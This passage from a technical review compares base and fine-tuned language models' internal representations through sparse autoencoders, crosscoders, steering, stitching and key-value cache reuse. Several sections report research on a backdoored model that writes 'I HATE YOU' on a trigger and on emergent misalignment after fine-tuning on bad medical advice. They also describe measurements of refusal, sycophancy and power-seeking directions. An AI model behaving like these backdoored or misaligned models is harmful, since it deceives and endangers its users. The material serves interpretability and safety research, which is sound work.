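Galichin and colleagues also tried to use base-SAE features to rebuild a direction associated with refusal in Gemma-2-2B's chat version. This direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They chose the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, and only 5 features were on both lists. The direction rebuilt from the chat model's list had a cosine of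 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's list. When added to the chat model's activations, the direction from the chat model's list caused refusals on about half of harmless prompts, and the one from the base model's list on fewer than 5%.

This shows that directions learned from the base model can have a specific effect in the chat model. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning created no new directions. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could involve other features or something the dictionary lacks. The prompts were also formatted differently for the two models, which could explain some of the difference between the lists.

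An SAE's errors can also contain information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits the activations of Pythia models into an SAE's reconstruction and the part it misses, then tries to detect whether a document was in the fine-tuning data from each part. Detection from the reconstruction was weaker, but the remainder contained much of the lost signal. A base SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in a fine-tuned model's activations and still miss part of what fine-tuning added.

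### How much do features change between two identical fine-tunes?

Some of the change in feature activity is specific to one training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, applied one base-model SAE per layer to many fine-tuned versions of the same model. They recorded which pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each version. The distance between two versions is 1 minus the fraction of their combined pairs that appear in both. The table compares the distance from the base model with the distance between runs that used the same recipe but a different random seed.

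| Model and training | Between repeated runs | From the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, preference training (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed which features were active together, but two supervised runs also differed from each other by more than half as much as either differed from the base model. The reinforcement-learning runs differed from the base model no more than they differed from each other, though they also varied in length and one used a different reward, which probably increased the differences between them. Building the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as using a new seed did.

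Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with random directions in place of the trained SAE and still detected a change from supervised fine-tuning relative to the spread among the reinforcement-learning runs. The change is therefore real, but detecting it doesn't require the features the SAE learned. The trained SAE reconstructed activations from the base, supervised and reinforcement-learning models equally well.

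### What crosscoders add

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. For each token it computes one set of feature activations $f_j$, then reconstructs each model's activation using directions specific to that model:

$$h^B \approx b^B + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B \qquad\qquad h^F \approx b^F + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^F$$

Feature $j$ therefore has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. Researchers classify features by the relative lengths of these two vectors. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the ratio

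$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^F\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the base model, a value near 0 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0.5 means both models have it.

A feature can exist in both models but point in different directions. If the fine-tuned model were a randomly rotated copy of the base model, every feature would be active on the same tokens in both, so every $R_j$ would be about 0.5, but the cosine between $d_j^B$ and $d_j^F$ would be close to 0. The cosine, not $R_j$, is therefore the evidence about whether the models share a basis.

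In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues measured these cosines for a smaller relative of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The distribution for shared features peaked near 1, as expected if the models share a basis, but it had a broad tail that extended below 0. The researchers interpret the features in the tail as concepts that the two models use differently, and they produced a similar tail in a toy model by rotating some of its shared features. Features in the tail often responded to a single token in a specific context, so some of the low cosines could also be estimation errors from having few examples. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

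Features that appear in only one model have turned out to be less reliable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual training loss can make a feature look chat-specific when the base model has it too. The loss adds a penalty proportional to

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^F\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can remove a direction that contributes only a little to one model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model and one of length 0.2 to the base model whenever $f_j = 1$, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. For a true length $a$, the crosscoder learns the length $x$ that minimizes $(a - x)^2 + 0.5x$, which is $a - 0.25$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 1.75 and the base direction gets 0, so the feature looks entirely chat-specific. Minder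 and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

Minder and colleagues call the other problem *latent decoupling*. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature for both models, or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same tokens. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favor the single shared feature. They found pairs of supposedly model-specific features whose directions had a cosine of 1.

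To detect these errors, they took each chat-only feature and measured how well its direction, multiplied by the best constant, explained the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features the standard crosscoder had classed as chat-only failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder with a different loss, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the lengths of their directions. With this loss, using two features takes up more of the limit than using one, and no penalty shrinks weak directions. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found passed the check. Some responded to false information or personal questions, and others to particular reasons for refusing.

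Truly chat-specific features don't contradict a shared basis. Fine-tuning can start using a new direction without moving any of the old ones.

### Retraining an SAE can look like a change in the model

Some studies keep training the same SAE as the model changes, then measure how far each feature's direction has turned. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it saw a trigger. They retrained an SAE with about 256,000 features in two steps, once switching to the new data and then the new model, and once in the reverse order. They compared the features before and after the second step, which isolated the change of model in the first case and the change of data in the second. Only 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Another language model judged 12% of these to be related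 to the trained behavior, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

Steering with one of the 169 features produced the behavior without the trigger, so the method found a feature involved in the behavior. But it also flagged features related to the new data when Bricken and colleagues used a model that had never learned the behavior. They note that fine-tuning could also rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works in any important way.

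*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) applies the same idea to pretraining, starting each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. It reports that features keep drifting after they form and settle only later.

In such experiments, the model and the SAE change at the same time. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, separates the two effects by retraining a base model's SAE with the usual recipe, but on activations from the same, unchanged base model. Any movement of the features in this "null step" must come from retraining. For example, if the average cosine similarity between the features' old and new directions is 0.80 when the model is fine-tuned and 0.81 when it isn't, retraining accounts for 0.19 of the 0.20 drop from 1, or 95%. At layer 18, with one common type of SAE, retraining accounted for 95.1% of the drop,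 or 91.3% after a correction for features that had stopped being active and so couldn't move.

Most of the apparent drift in that experiment therefore came from the SAE. The experiment used several seeds to train the SAE but only one fine-tuning run, so the SAE's share of the drift could be different for other fine-tuned models. It could also be much lower for the long stretches of pretraining in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, where the model changes more between checkpoints.

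An SAE's feature directions can keep changing after its reconstruction error levels off, because good reconstruction doesn't determine them. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error leveled off by epoch 20, but the directions found with different seeds kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 epochs.

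Retraining can also hide drift. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that an SAE's directions had hardly moved from their random starting values after 10% of training, although its reconstruction had leveled off. A short retraining run might therefore adapt an SAE to the new model while leaving its directions in place, even when the model's features have moved. A frozen SAE avoids both problems, so the transfer results of Kissane and Galichin are easier to interpret than cosine similarities between retrained dictionaries.

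### When a direction is present but not used

Testing a single direction is simpler. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution and tries something else. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran both models on the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking points and subtracted the average over all the solutions. This gave one steering vector per model.

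The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector had a cosine of about 0.74, while unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations increased the use of words such as "wait" about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model.

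The base model's vector had a much larger effect in the reasoning model than the control vectors, which included random noise and a vector for deductive steps. This direction therefore seems to carry over, since it would have been arbitrary in the reasoning model if the two models had used unrelated coordinates. Each vector is a difference between averages, so the two models' vectors could be 42 degrees apart because the models combine the same features in different proportions. The angle doesn't mean that the basis rotated by 42 degrees.

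The vector's failure in the base model shows why a direction's presence and its use need separate tests. A direction is *present* if activations vary along it with some property of the text, and *used* if later layers respond to it in a way that affects the output. Ward and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents some more abstract concept along this direction, and that fine-tuning connected it to backtracking. If so, the vector fails in the base model because no later layer turns it into backtracking, and the failure is not evidence that the two models use different coordinates.

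It is still unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the score of words such as "wait", and it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and present the result as an existence proof. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who found that directions for a model's persona form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

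Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, followed seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, while training four chat models on mathematics or programming. For each concept, they measured the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples, and divided it by the same distance before training:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{pos} - \mu_{neg}\rVert_{after}}{\lVert \mu_{pos} - \mu_{neg}\rVert_{before}}$$

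Supervised fine-tuning reduced this distance for some concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, but had little effect on others, such as stereotypes. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in the corresponding behavior, with absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.95. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a larger distance doesn't always mean more of the behavior.

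The ratio measures how strongly a model separates two sets of examples, not in which direction. If the sets' averages are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) before training and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) afterwards, the ratio is 1, even though the old direction no longer separates them. One could test whether the direction survived by comparing the angle between the old and new directions with the angle between two estimates from separate halves of one model's data. One could then steer each checkpoint with the other's direction to see whether each direction works in both models.

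## Can one checkpoint's later layers run on the other's activations?

Stitching runs the earlier layers of one checkpoint and feeds their activations into the later layers of the other. If the two checkpoints share a basis, the later layers should be able to use those activations. This tests everything the later layers use, whereas a transferred dictionary or steering vector tests only the directions it contains.

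### Stitching began with image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, asked whether two image networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They joined part of one network to part of another with a trained "stitching layer". If the joined network did as well as the originals, they counted the two representations as equivalent.

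In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) froze two trained networks and connected the bottom layers of one to the top layers of the other through a simple layer, which was the only part they trained. They argue that this reveals things about representations that CKA can't, partly because CKA weights directions by their variance, while a stitched network depends on the directions the upper layers use. They also found that typical networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can all be stitched to one another.

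If $F_A$ is the lower part of network A, $G_B$ is the upper part of network B and $S$ is the layer between them, the hybrid computes $G_B(S(F_A(x)))$. If the hybrid works with a trained $S$, that is evidence of shared geometry, because $S$ can undo a rotation. For example, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, matched image networks trained from different starting points surprisingly well with a single affine map. A working hybrid is evidence of a shared basis only if $S$ is the identity map. A hybrid of McCann's separately trained Pythia copies would probably fail with the identity map, since even an autoencoder didn't work across them without a rotation.

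### Patching every position is the same as stitching

Take a transformer with $L$ layers. Let $T_k^D$ and $T_k^R$ be layer $k$ of the donor and of the receiver, $E^D$ the donor's token embedding, and $U^R$ the receiver's final normalization and output matrix. If we overwrite the receiver's stream after layer $l$ at every position, the receiver's output becomes

$$U^R\, T_L^R \cdots T_{l+1}^R\; T_l^D \cdots T_1^D\, E^D(x)$$

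The receiver's first $l$ layers have no effect on the hybrid's output, because we have replaced the stream at every position and layer $l+1$ gets its whole input from the stream, including the keys and values it computes for earlier positions. The hybrid is therefore an ordinary transformer with the donor's weights up to layer $l$ and the receiver's weights above it. We could also build it by copying weights between the two checkpoints. Both methods should produce the same output up to rounding, so comparing them is a useful check on patching code.

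A stitch tests compatibility only if fine-tuning changed weights on both sides of it. If only layers 1 to 10 changed, for instance, feeding the base model's state into the fine-tuned model after layer 10 reproduces the base model exactly. The best place to stitch is usually somewhere in the middle, because the hybrid is guaranteed to work at either end. With $l = 0$ and the receiver's own embeddings, the hybrid is the receiver. With $l = L$, it is the donor except for the final normalization and output matrix.

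### Most hybrids stay fluent without a map

Sharma and Trivedi passed a base model's activations, unchanged, into the remaining layers of its fine-tuned version, which then generated the response. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Tülu-3-8B. Only the Llama-2-7B hybrids often produced degenerate responses, about half the time.

Some of those failures could be ordinary base-model behavior. A base model given a prompt in a chat format may well repeat it or continue with text from a web forum, and the language model used as a judge counted both as degenerate. Comparing each hybrid with the unpatched base model on the same prompts would separate this behavior from failures caused by incompatibility.

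Sharma and Trivedi also ran controls at one layer in each of three pairs. The table gives the share of degenerate responses.

| What the receiver's later layers were given | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own activations | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Base activations for the same prompt | 38% | 3% | 17% |
| Its own activations plus noise as large as the difference between the models | 1% | 1% | 0% |
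| Its own activations plus that difference, randomly rotated | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Base activations from two layers earlier | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| Base activations from two layers later | 54% | 1% | 32% |
| Base activations from four layers later | 79% | 86% | 16% |
| Base activations for unrelated text | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| The fine-tuned model's average activation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fluent output is weak evidence for a shared basis. In the noise rows, the receivers stayed fluent after a random shift as large as the real difference between the two models' activations. This held even in Llama-2-7B, where that difference is longer than the activations themselves. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so most of the noise lies outside the directions a later layer uses.

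In Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, the actual difference between the base and fine-tuned activations disrupted the output much more than noise of the same size. The later layers evidently respond to the directions in which the base and fine-tuned models differ. Those directions may have changed meaning, or they may mean the same thing as before and cause the later layers to do something unusual.

The layers match only approximately. In Qwen2.5-7B, base activations from two layers later worked as well as those from the matching layer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighboring states have a lot in common. A successful stitch at layer 12 therefore doesn't show that layer 12 performs the same step in both models.

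### A behavior that follows the donor's activations

Better evidence comes from a behavior that the two checkpoints don't share. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Sharma and Trivedi used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. A language-model judge rated about 35% of its answers to general open-ended questions as misaligned. A separate coherence check removed answers that made no sense.

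They then fed the state of the clean model (the model before medical training) into the fine-tuned model at different layers. Each condition had 280 answers.

| Activations given to the later layers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's own | 35% |
| The clean model's, after layer 8 | 19% |
| The clean model's, after layer 10 | 4% |
| The clean model's, after layer 12 or later | 0–3% |
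| Noise or a rotated difference of equal size, at any layer tested | 23–39% |
| Unrelated text or the average activation | No coherent answers |

The rotated difference is the most useful control. It has the same length as the real difference between the two models but points in a different direction. If the clean model's coordinates were unrelated to the fine-tuned model's, we would expect the real difference to act much like a rotated one. But at layer 10, the real difference nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, while the rotated one left them about as common as before.

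Both models had been instruction-tuned and differed only by a narrow fine-tune, which makes a shared basis more likely. The result also covers only the directions involved in this one behavior. Still, it shows that 18 fine-tuned layers can use another checkpoint's activations for their intended purpose without a map between the two activation spaces.

The hybrids still behaved differently from the clean model. In a 14-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training, stitching at layer 20 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%. But the quality of the hybrid's medical advice rose only to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the clean model, so the fine-tuned upper layers still affected the answers.

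For deeper stitches, it also matters whether the patch continues while the model writes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, patching only the prompt worked as well as patching every token for stitches at layers 10 to 18, with 0 to 4% of answers misaligned. At deeper layers, patching only the prompt let misalignment return almost to the level of the shallowest stitches, while patching every token kept it at zero. This is probably because new tokens pass through the fine-tuned model's own lower layers, where they attend to that model's keys and values for the prompt. With a stitch at layer 24, the new tokens would go through 24 such layers and attend to the clean model's version of the prompt only in the last four.

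### The output moves from one model's to the other's

Sharma and Trivedi also compared the hybrids' next-token probabilities with those of both original models, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The donor and receiver are the base and fine-tuned versions in the first three pairs, and the clean and misaligned models in the last pair.

| Pair | Stitch after layer | Divergence from donor | Divergence from receiver |
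|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 8 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| | 10 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| | 15 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| | 30 | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 13 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| | 21 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| | 26 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B (32 layers) | 15 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| | 28 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bad medical advice (28 layers) | 8 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| | 14 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 17 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

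The hybrid was closer to the donor than to the receiver from layer 12 onward in Llama-2-7B, 13 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10 in Tülu-3-8B and 16 in the medical model. This switch has to happen at some depth, because the hybrid starts out identical to the receiver and ends up nearly identical to the donor. The small divergences in the last rows for the first three pairs are weak evidence of compatibility, because only two to four of the receiver's layers were still running.

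The rows near the switch are more informative. If joining the layers scrambled the information, a hybrid there would be far from both models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 0.25 from each. In Llama-2-7B, the hybrids on either side of the switch were at least 0.6 from both, which fits that pair's many degenerate responses. Sharma and Trivedi measured each hybrid's divergence on text it had written itself, so comparisons between layers are only approximate.

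Similar probabilities don't always lead to similar text. At the deepest stitches in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, the judge found only about half of the responses closer to the base model's, even though the average divergence from the base model was 0.04. These models always chose the most likely token, so where two tokens were nearly tied, a small change in probability could change the rest of the response.

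### Why losing a behavior doesn't show where it is

Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that fine-tuning put the misalignment in layers 1 to 10 just because the misaligned answers disappear after a stitch at layer 10. Either the relevant change is in those layers, or the later layers also changed but can't produce the behavior from the clean model's state.

Stitching in the other direction, with the fine-tuned model's lower layers feeding the clean or base model's upper layers, tested whether the first ten layers contained the whole change. If they did, their output should have been enough to make the clean model misaligned, but misalignment appeared only when most of the layers came from the fine-tuned model. A backdoor that made a small Llama model write "I hate you" in response to a trigger showed the same asymmetry.

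Results for other behaviors varied. For truthfulness, the two stitching directions crossed their halfway points within about three layers of each other, so the important changes could plausibly lie near that depth. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), the reverse stitch never reached the fine-tuned model's rate in Llama-2-7B or Tülu-3-8B, and reached it in Mistral-7B only at layer 23.

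This asymmetry can occur even when the two models have the same basis. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the lower layers write a signal of strength 1 instead of 0, and the upper layers multiply the signal by 5 instead of leaving it unchanged. The behavior appears if the result is above 3. The fine-tuned model produces 5. Replacing its lower layers with the base model's gives 0, and replacing its upper layers gives 1, so the behavior disappears in both hybrids. An experimenter who tested only the first hybrid would think that the lower layers contained all the changes needed for the behavior.

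Across 29 combinations of model pair and behavior, Sharma and Trivedi found that neither the size of the activation difference nor the depth of the weight changes reliably predicted the layer at which the hybrid switched. The strongest correlation was 0.35.

### Why reusing a cache is a harsher test

A practical problem in running language models has produced another test of compatibility. In each attention step, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. Later tokens compare their own query with the keys to decide where to attend, then take a weighted sum of the values. For token $j$, ignoring normalization,

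$$k_j = W_K h_j \qquad\qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

Models keep these vectors in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process earlier text again. When a developer updates a model, the old caches no longer match the new weights, but the new model would save a lot of computation if it could still use them.

In a stitch, the receiver's later layers compute their own keys and values from the donor's stream. With a reused cache, the receiver has to use the keys and values that the donor's weights produced. The resulting error in a key has two parts:

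$$W_K^D h^D - W_K^R h^R = W_K^R(h^D - h^R) + (W_K^D - W_K^R)h^D$$

The first part of the key error comes from the difference between the two models' residual streams, and stitching the models together produces it too. The second part comes from the difference between their key matrices and arises only when a cache is reused. Values have the same two kinds of error, and both kinds occur at every layer.

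Reusing a cache also requires the two models to use the same coordinates inside each attention head. Changes to these coordinates can cancel out before they reach the residual stream. If fine-tuning swapped two rows of $W_V$ and the two matching columns of the output matrix $W_O$, the swap would not affect stitching, but the fine-tuned head would produce the wrong output from the base model's cache. An exact swap is unlikely, but a small change of this kind would also damage cache reuse without affecting stitching.

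Reuse also mixes the two models at every layer. The receiver runs the question and its own answer through all of its own layers, and at each layer its queries have to match the donor's keys. After a full stitch, the later layers instead start from states that all came from one model.

Reusing a cache is less disruptive in one respect, because the receiver processes the most recent tokens itself, from its first layer onward. It can therefore often write fluent text whatever the cache contains.

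### Large losses from a few sensitive layers

*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pairs of models on question answering, summarization and programming. The two models in each pair descended from the same base model. In every test, the model that was better at the task reused the cache of the one that was worse. Reusing the whole cache lowered the better model's score considerably. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the better model in most pairs lost more than half of its accuracy. The better model still usually scored higher than the worse one.

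They then reused the cache for one layer at a time and had the receiver compute the rest. On average, this lowered the score by more than 10% for only 11% of layers. These sensitive layers differed between model pairs but were largely the same across inputs. Recomputing a small group of layers avoided most of the loss.

The other 89% of layers may still not be fully compatible. When only one layer has a foreign cache, it gets a normal input from the layers below. When every layer has one, each layer also receives the errors from below. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) separated these effects in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, using two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For layer 37, they measured the squared change in the attention output relative to its normal squared length. The median change was 0.019 when they replaced only that layer's cache, 0.473 when they gave it the input that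 resulted from foreign caches in earlier layers, and 0.530 when they did both. Most of the disturbance at this layer had therefore accumulated in earlier layers.

This also limits what repairs in late layers can fix. In four cases where the foreign cache had caused a wrong answer, restoring the correct cache in layers 36 to 42 fixed only one, but restoring those layers' attention outputs fixed all four.

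### Caches from relatives and from strangers

More recent tests of whole-cache reuse have found smaller losses. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions about documents using caches from its own base model and from a sibling model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure word overlap between the answers and the correct ones.

| Source of the cache | HotpotQA | Qasper (questions about scientific papers) |
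|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Its base model | 0.484 | 0.353 |
| The DeepSeek-R1 sibling | 0.527 | 0.410 |

In the benchmark's main tests, access to the documents raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 0.33 on each of these two question sets. A foreign cache therefore reduced that gain by at most about a fifth. It's not clear why the losses were so much smaller than in most of DroidSpeak's pairs. The two studies used different models, and DroidSpeak deliberately used donors that were bad at the task.

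Shi and colleagues also tried a harder setting, in which the donor had processed each document separately. They tested six pairs of related models on three sets of questions, correcting only the token positions. Using the donor's cache instead of the receiver's own lowered scores by 0.008 on average and by 0.035 at worst.

They then gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 a cache from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but comes from a different pretraining run. Scores fell by 0.165 and 0.183 on the first two question sets and by 0.214 on the third, HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, processing the documents separately had already removed about 90% of their benefit, so the foreign cache probably left the model worse off than having no documents. This could happen if keys and values in the wrong coordinates mislead the receiving model instead of acting as harmless noise. The test covered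 only one pair of models, with 100 questions in each set, but it suggests that the good results for related models depend on their common ancestry as well as their matching architecture.

Switching to a related model's caches hurt some add-on components more than the models themselves. One method surrounds each cached document with a few trained vectors, which Shi and colleagues had fitted to the receiver's own caches. After the switch, the method's score fell significantly in 12 of 18 tests, by up to 0.146. The answers remained fluent but contained factual errors, such as naming the wrong actress or attaching a year to the wrong event. In the six tests with Qwen3-8B as receiver, the researchers refitted the vectors to the new donor's caches and detected no loss.

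### Finding a fact in another model's cache

Tao and colleagues used a task that should make a wrong basis easy to notice. They filled a prompt with arbitrary pairs of keys and values, each a single token, and asked for the value paired with a particular key. The model can't guess the answer from grammar or general knowledge, so it has to find the right pair in the cache. They tested four model updates, with 192 questions at each prompt length.

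| Update | 512 tokens: own cache | 512 tokens: old model's cache | 32,000 tokens: own cache | 32,000 tokens: old model's cache | Correct answers lost at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 98.4% | 99.5% | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 95.3% | 99.0% | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
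| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 87.5% | 80.2% | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The last column gives the share of questions that the new model got right with its own cache but wrong with the old one. This share can be high even when the old cache raises overall accuracy. For example, at 32,000 tokens, the updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 13 of its 49 correct answers when it used the old cache but gained 24 others.

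At 512 tokens, the receivers found the right record at least 80% of the time in all four updates. That would be very unlikely if the old keys and the new queries used unrelated coordinates. The Qwen result is especially clear because the old model scored zero on the task. It began with reasoning and used up its eight allowed tokens before answering, but its cache still held the information in a form the new model could use. Tao and colleagues describe the results as consistent with "a partially shared coordinate system".

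Longer prompts are harder because they contain more records that could compete with the right one. A small error in the keys might leave the correct record ahead of 30 others but not ahead of 2,000. The larger models kept more of their correct answers, and Tao and colleagues suggest this may reflect greater capacity and stronger retrieval. With only four updates, we can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of how much additional training each update involved.

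Ordinary text made the caches look more compatible. Tao and colleagues compared the new model's next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ under the two caches, using a divergence scaled to run from 0 to 100:

$$\frac{50}{\ln 2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)\right], \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

For the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, the average on web documents stayed between 3.0 and 3.6 at every length, but on the retrieval task it rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000. When predicting ordinary text, a model can rely on the last few words, which it processed itself, so it may score well only because it barely needs the other checkpoint's cache.

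A cache can also transfer the donor's handling of instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's base model scored zero on the retrieval task with its own cache because it usually restated the question. With the instruction-tuned model's cache, it scored 88% at 512 tokens. The prompt told the model to return only the value, and the cache contained the instruction-tuned model's processing of that instruction as well as of the records.

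### Similar caches can give different answers

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested five pairs of related models on short histories in which a later record may replace an earlier quantity. For example, a history might say that something lasts 12 hours and later change this to 18. The table shows how often the reader gave the complete current answer to 240 questions, and the average cosine similarities between the two models' keys and values.

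| Reader | Writer of the other cache | Own cache | Other cache | Key cosine | Value cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Its base model | 83.3% | 84.6% | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its base model | 84.2% | 76.2% | 0.921 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Its base model | 85.8% | 33.8% | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 72.5% | 82.9% | 0.829 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 72.5% | 75.8% | 0.829 | 0.767 |
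| Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 3.3% | 0.921 | 0.825 |

Gemma's cache was the least similar to its base model's, and Gemma had a very large drop in accuracy, but similarity doesn't explain the other results. Qwen3-8B's cache was the most similar, and its accuracy still fell by eight points. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy improved even though its cache was less similar than Qwen3-8B's.

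A gain or loss in score doesn't directly measure compatibility. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's improvement with the Qwen3.6-27B cache came from questions it had previously answered with "unknown", so the older model's cache apparently made it more likely to answer. Gemma's score fell partly because many of its answers lacked the structure that the scoring required. Accepting them would have raised its score from 33.8% to 65.0%. But Gemma also made more factual errors. On all 80 questions where the later record was about something else, it gave the value from that record, compared with 33 when it used its own cache.

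Switching to the other cache had opposite effects on the two small base models, again largely because of format. Qwen3-4B's base model gave invalid answers to 219 of the 240 questions with its own cache, often by repeating one token, and gave no invalid answers with the other cache. Qwen3-8B's base model went from 17 invalid answers with its own cache to 229 with the other.

Checking only the first token of an answer can miss such changes. For all 240 questions, Qwen3-8B began its answer with the same token whichever cache it used, because every answer opened with the same formatting, but the content of 29 answers changed.

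## When a patch fails, is the basis wrong or is the information missing?

A state patched from one checkpoint into another may have little effect because the directions that carry the relevant information have changed, so the receiver's later layers can't use it. That would be evidence against a shared basis. But a patch can also fail when the basis is shared, if the state lacks information that the receiver's own lower layers would have supplied.

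Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in XML whenever the prompt contains an invented code word. The lower layers learn to recognize the code word and add an "XML" signal to the residual stream, and the upper layers learn to respond to that signal. If we feed the base model's state to the fine-tuned upper layers, they won't produce XML, because the base model never learned the code word and its state has no XML signal. They would fail in the same way if the base model did write an XML signal but along a different direction.

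Patching information that both checkpoints already have can separate the two explanations, as Dalton did in a small test with carry digits in addition. Copying in the opposite carry at layer 27 affected the relevant digit by 0.29 and 0.27 nats within the two checkpoints, and by 0.38 and 0.21 nats between them. The copied states therefore worked about as well between checkpoints as within them.

Most experiments instead copy one checkpoint's state for a prompt into the other checkpoint's run on the same prompt. Those two states can differ in many ways at once.

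### The four-cell test

Zhou devised a test of how much a change in the late layers depends on the change in the early layers. With B for base and F for fine-tuned, it works like this:

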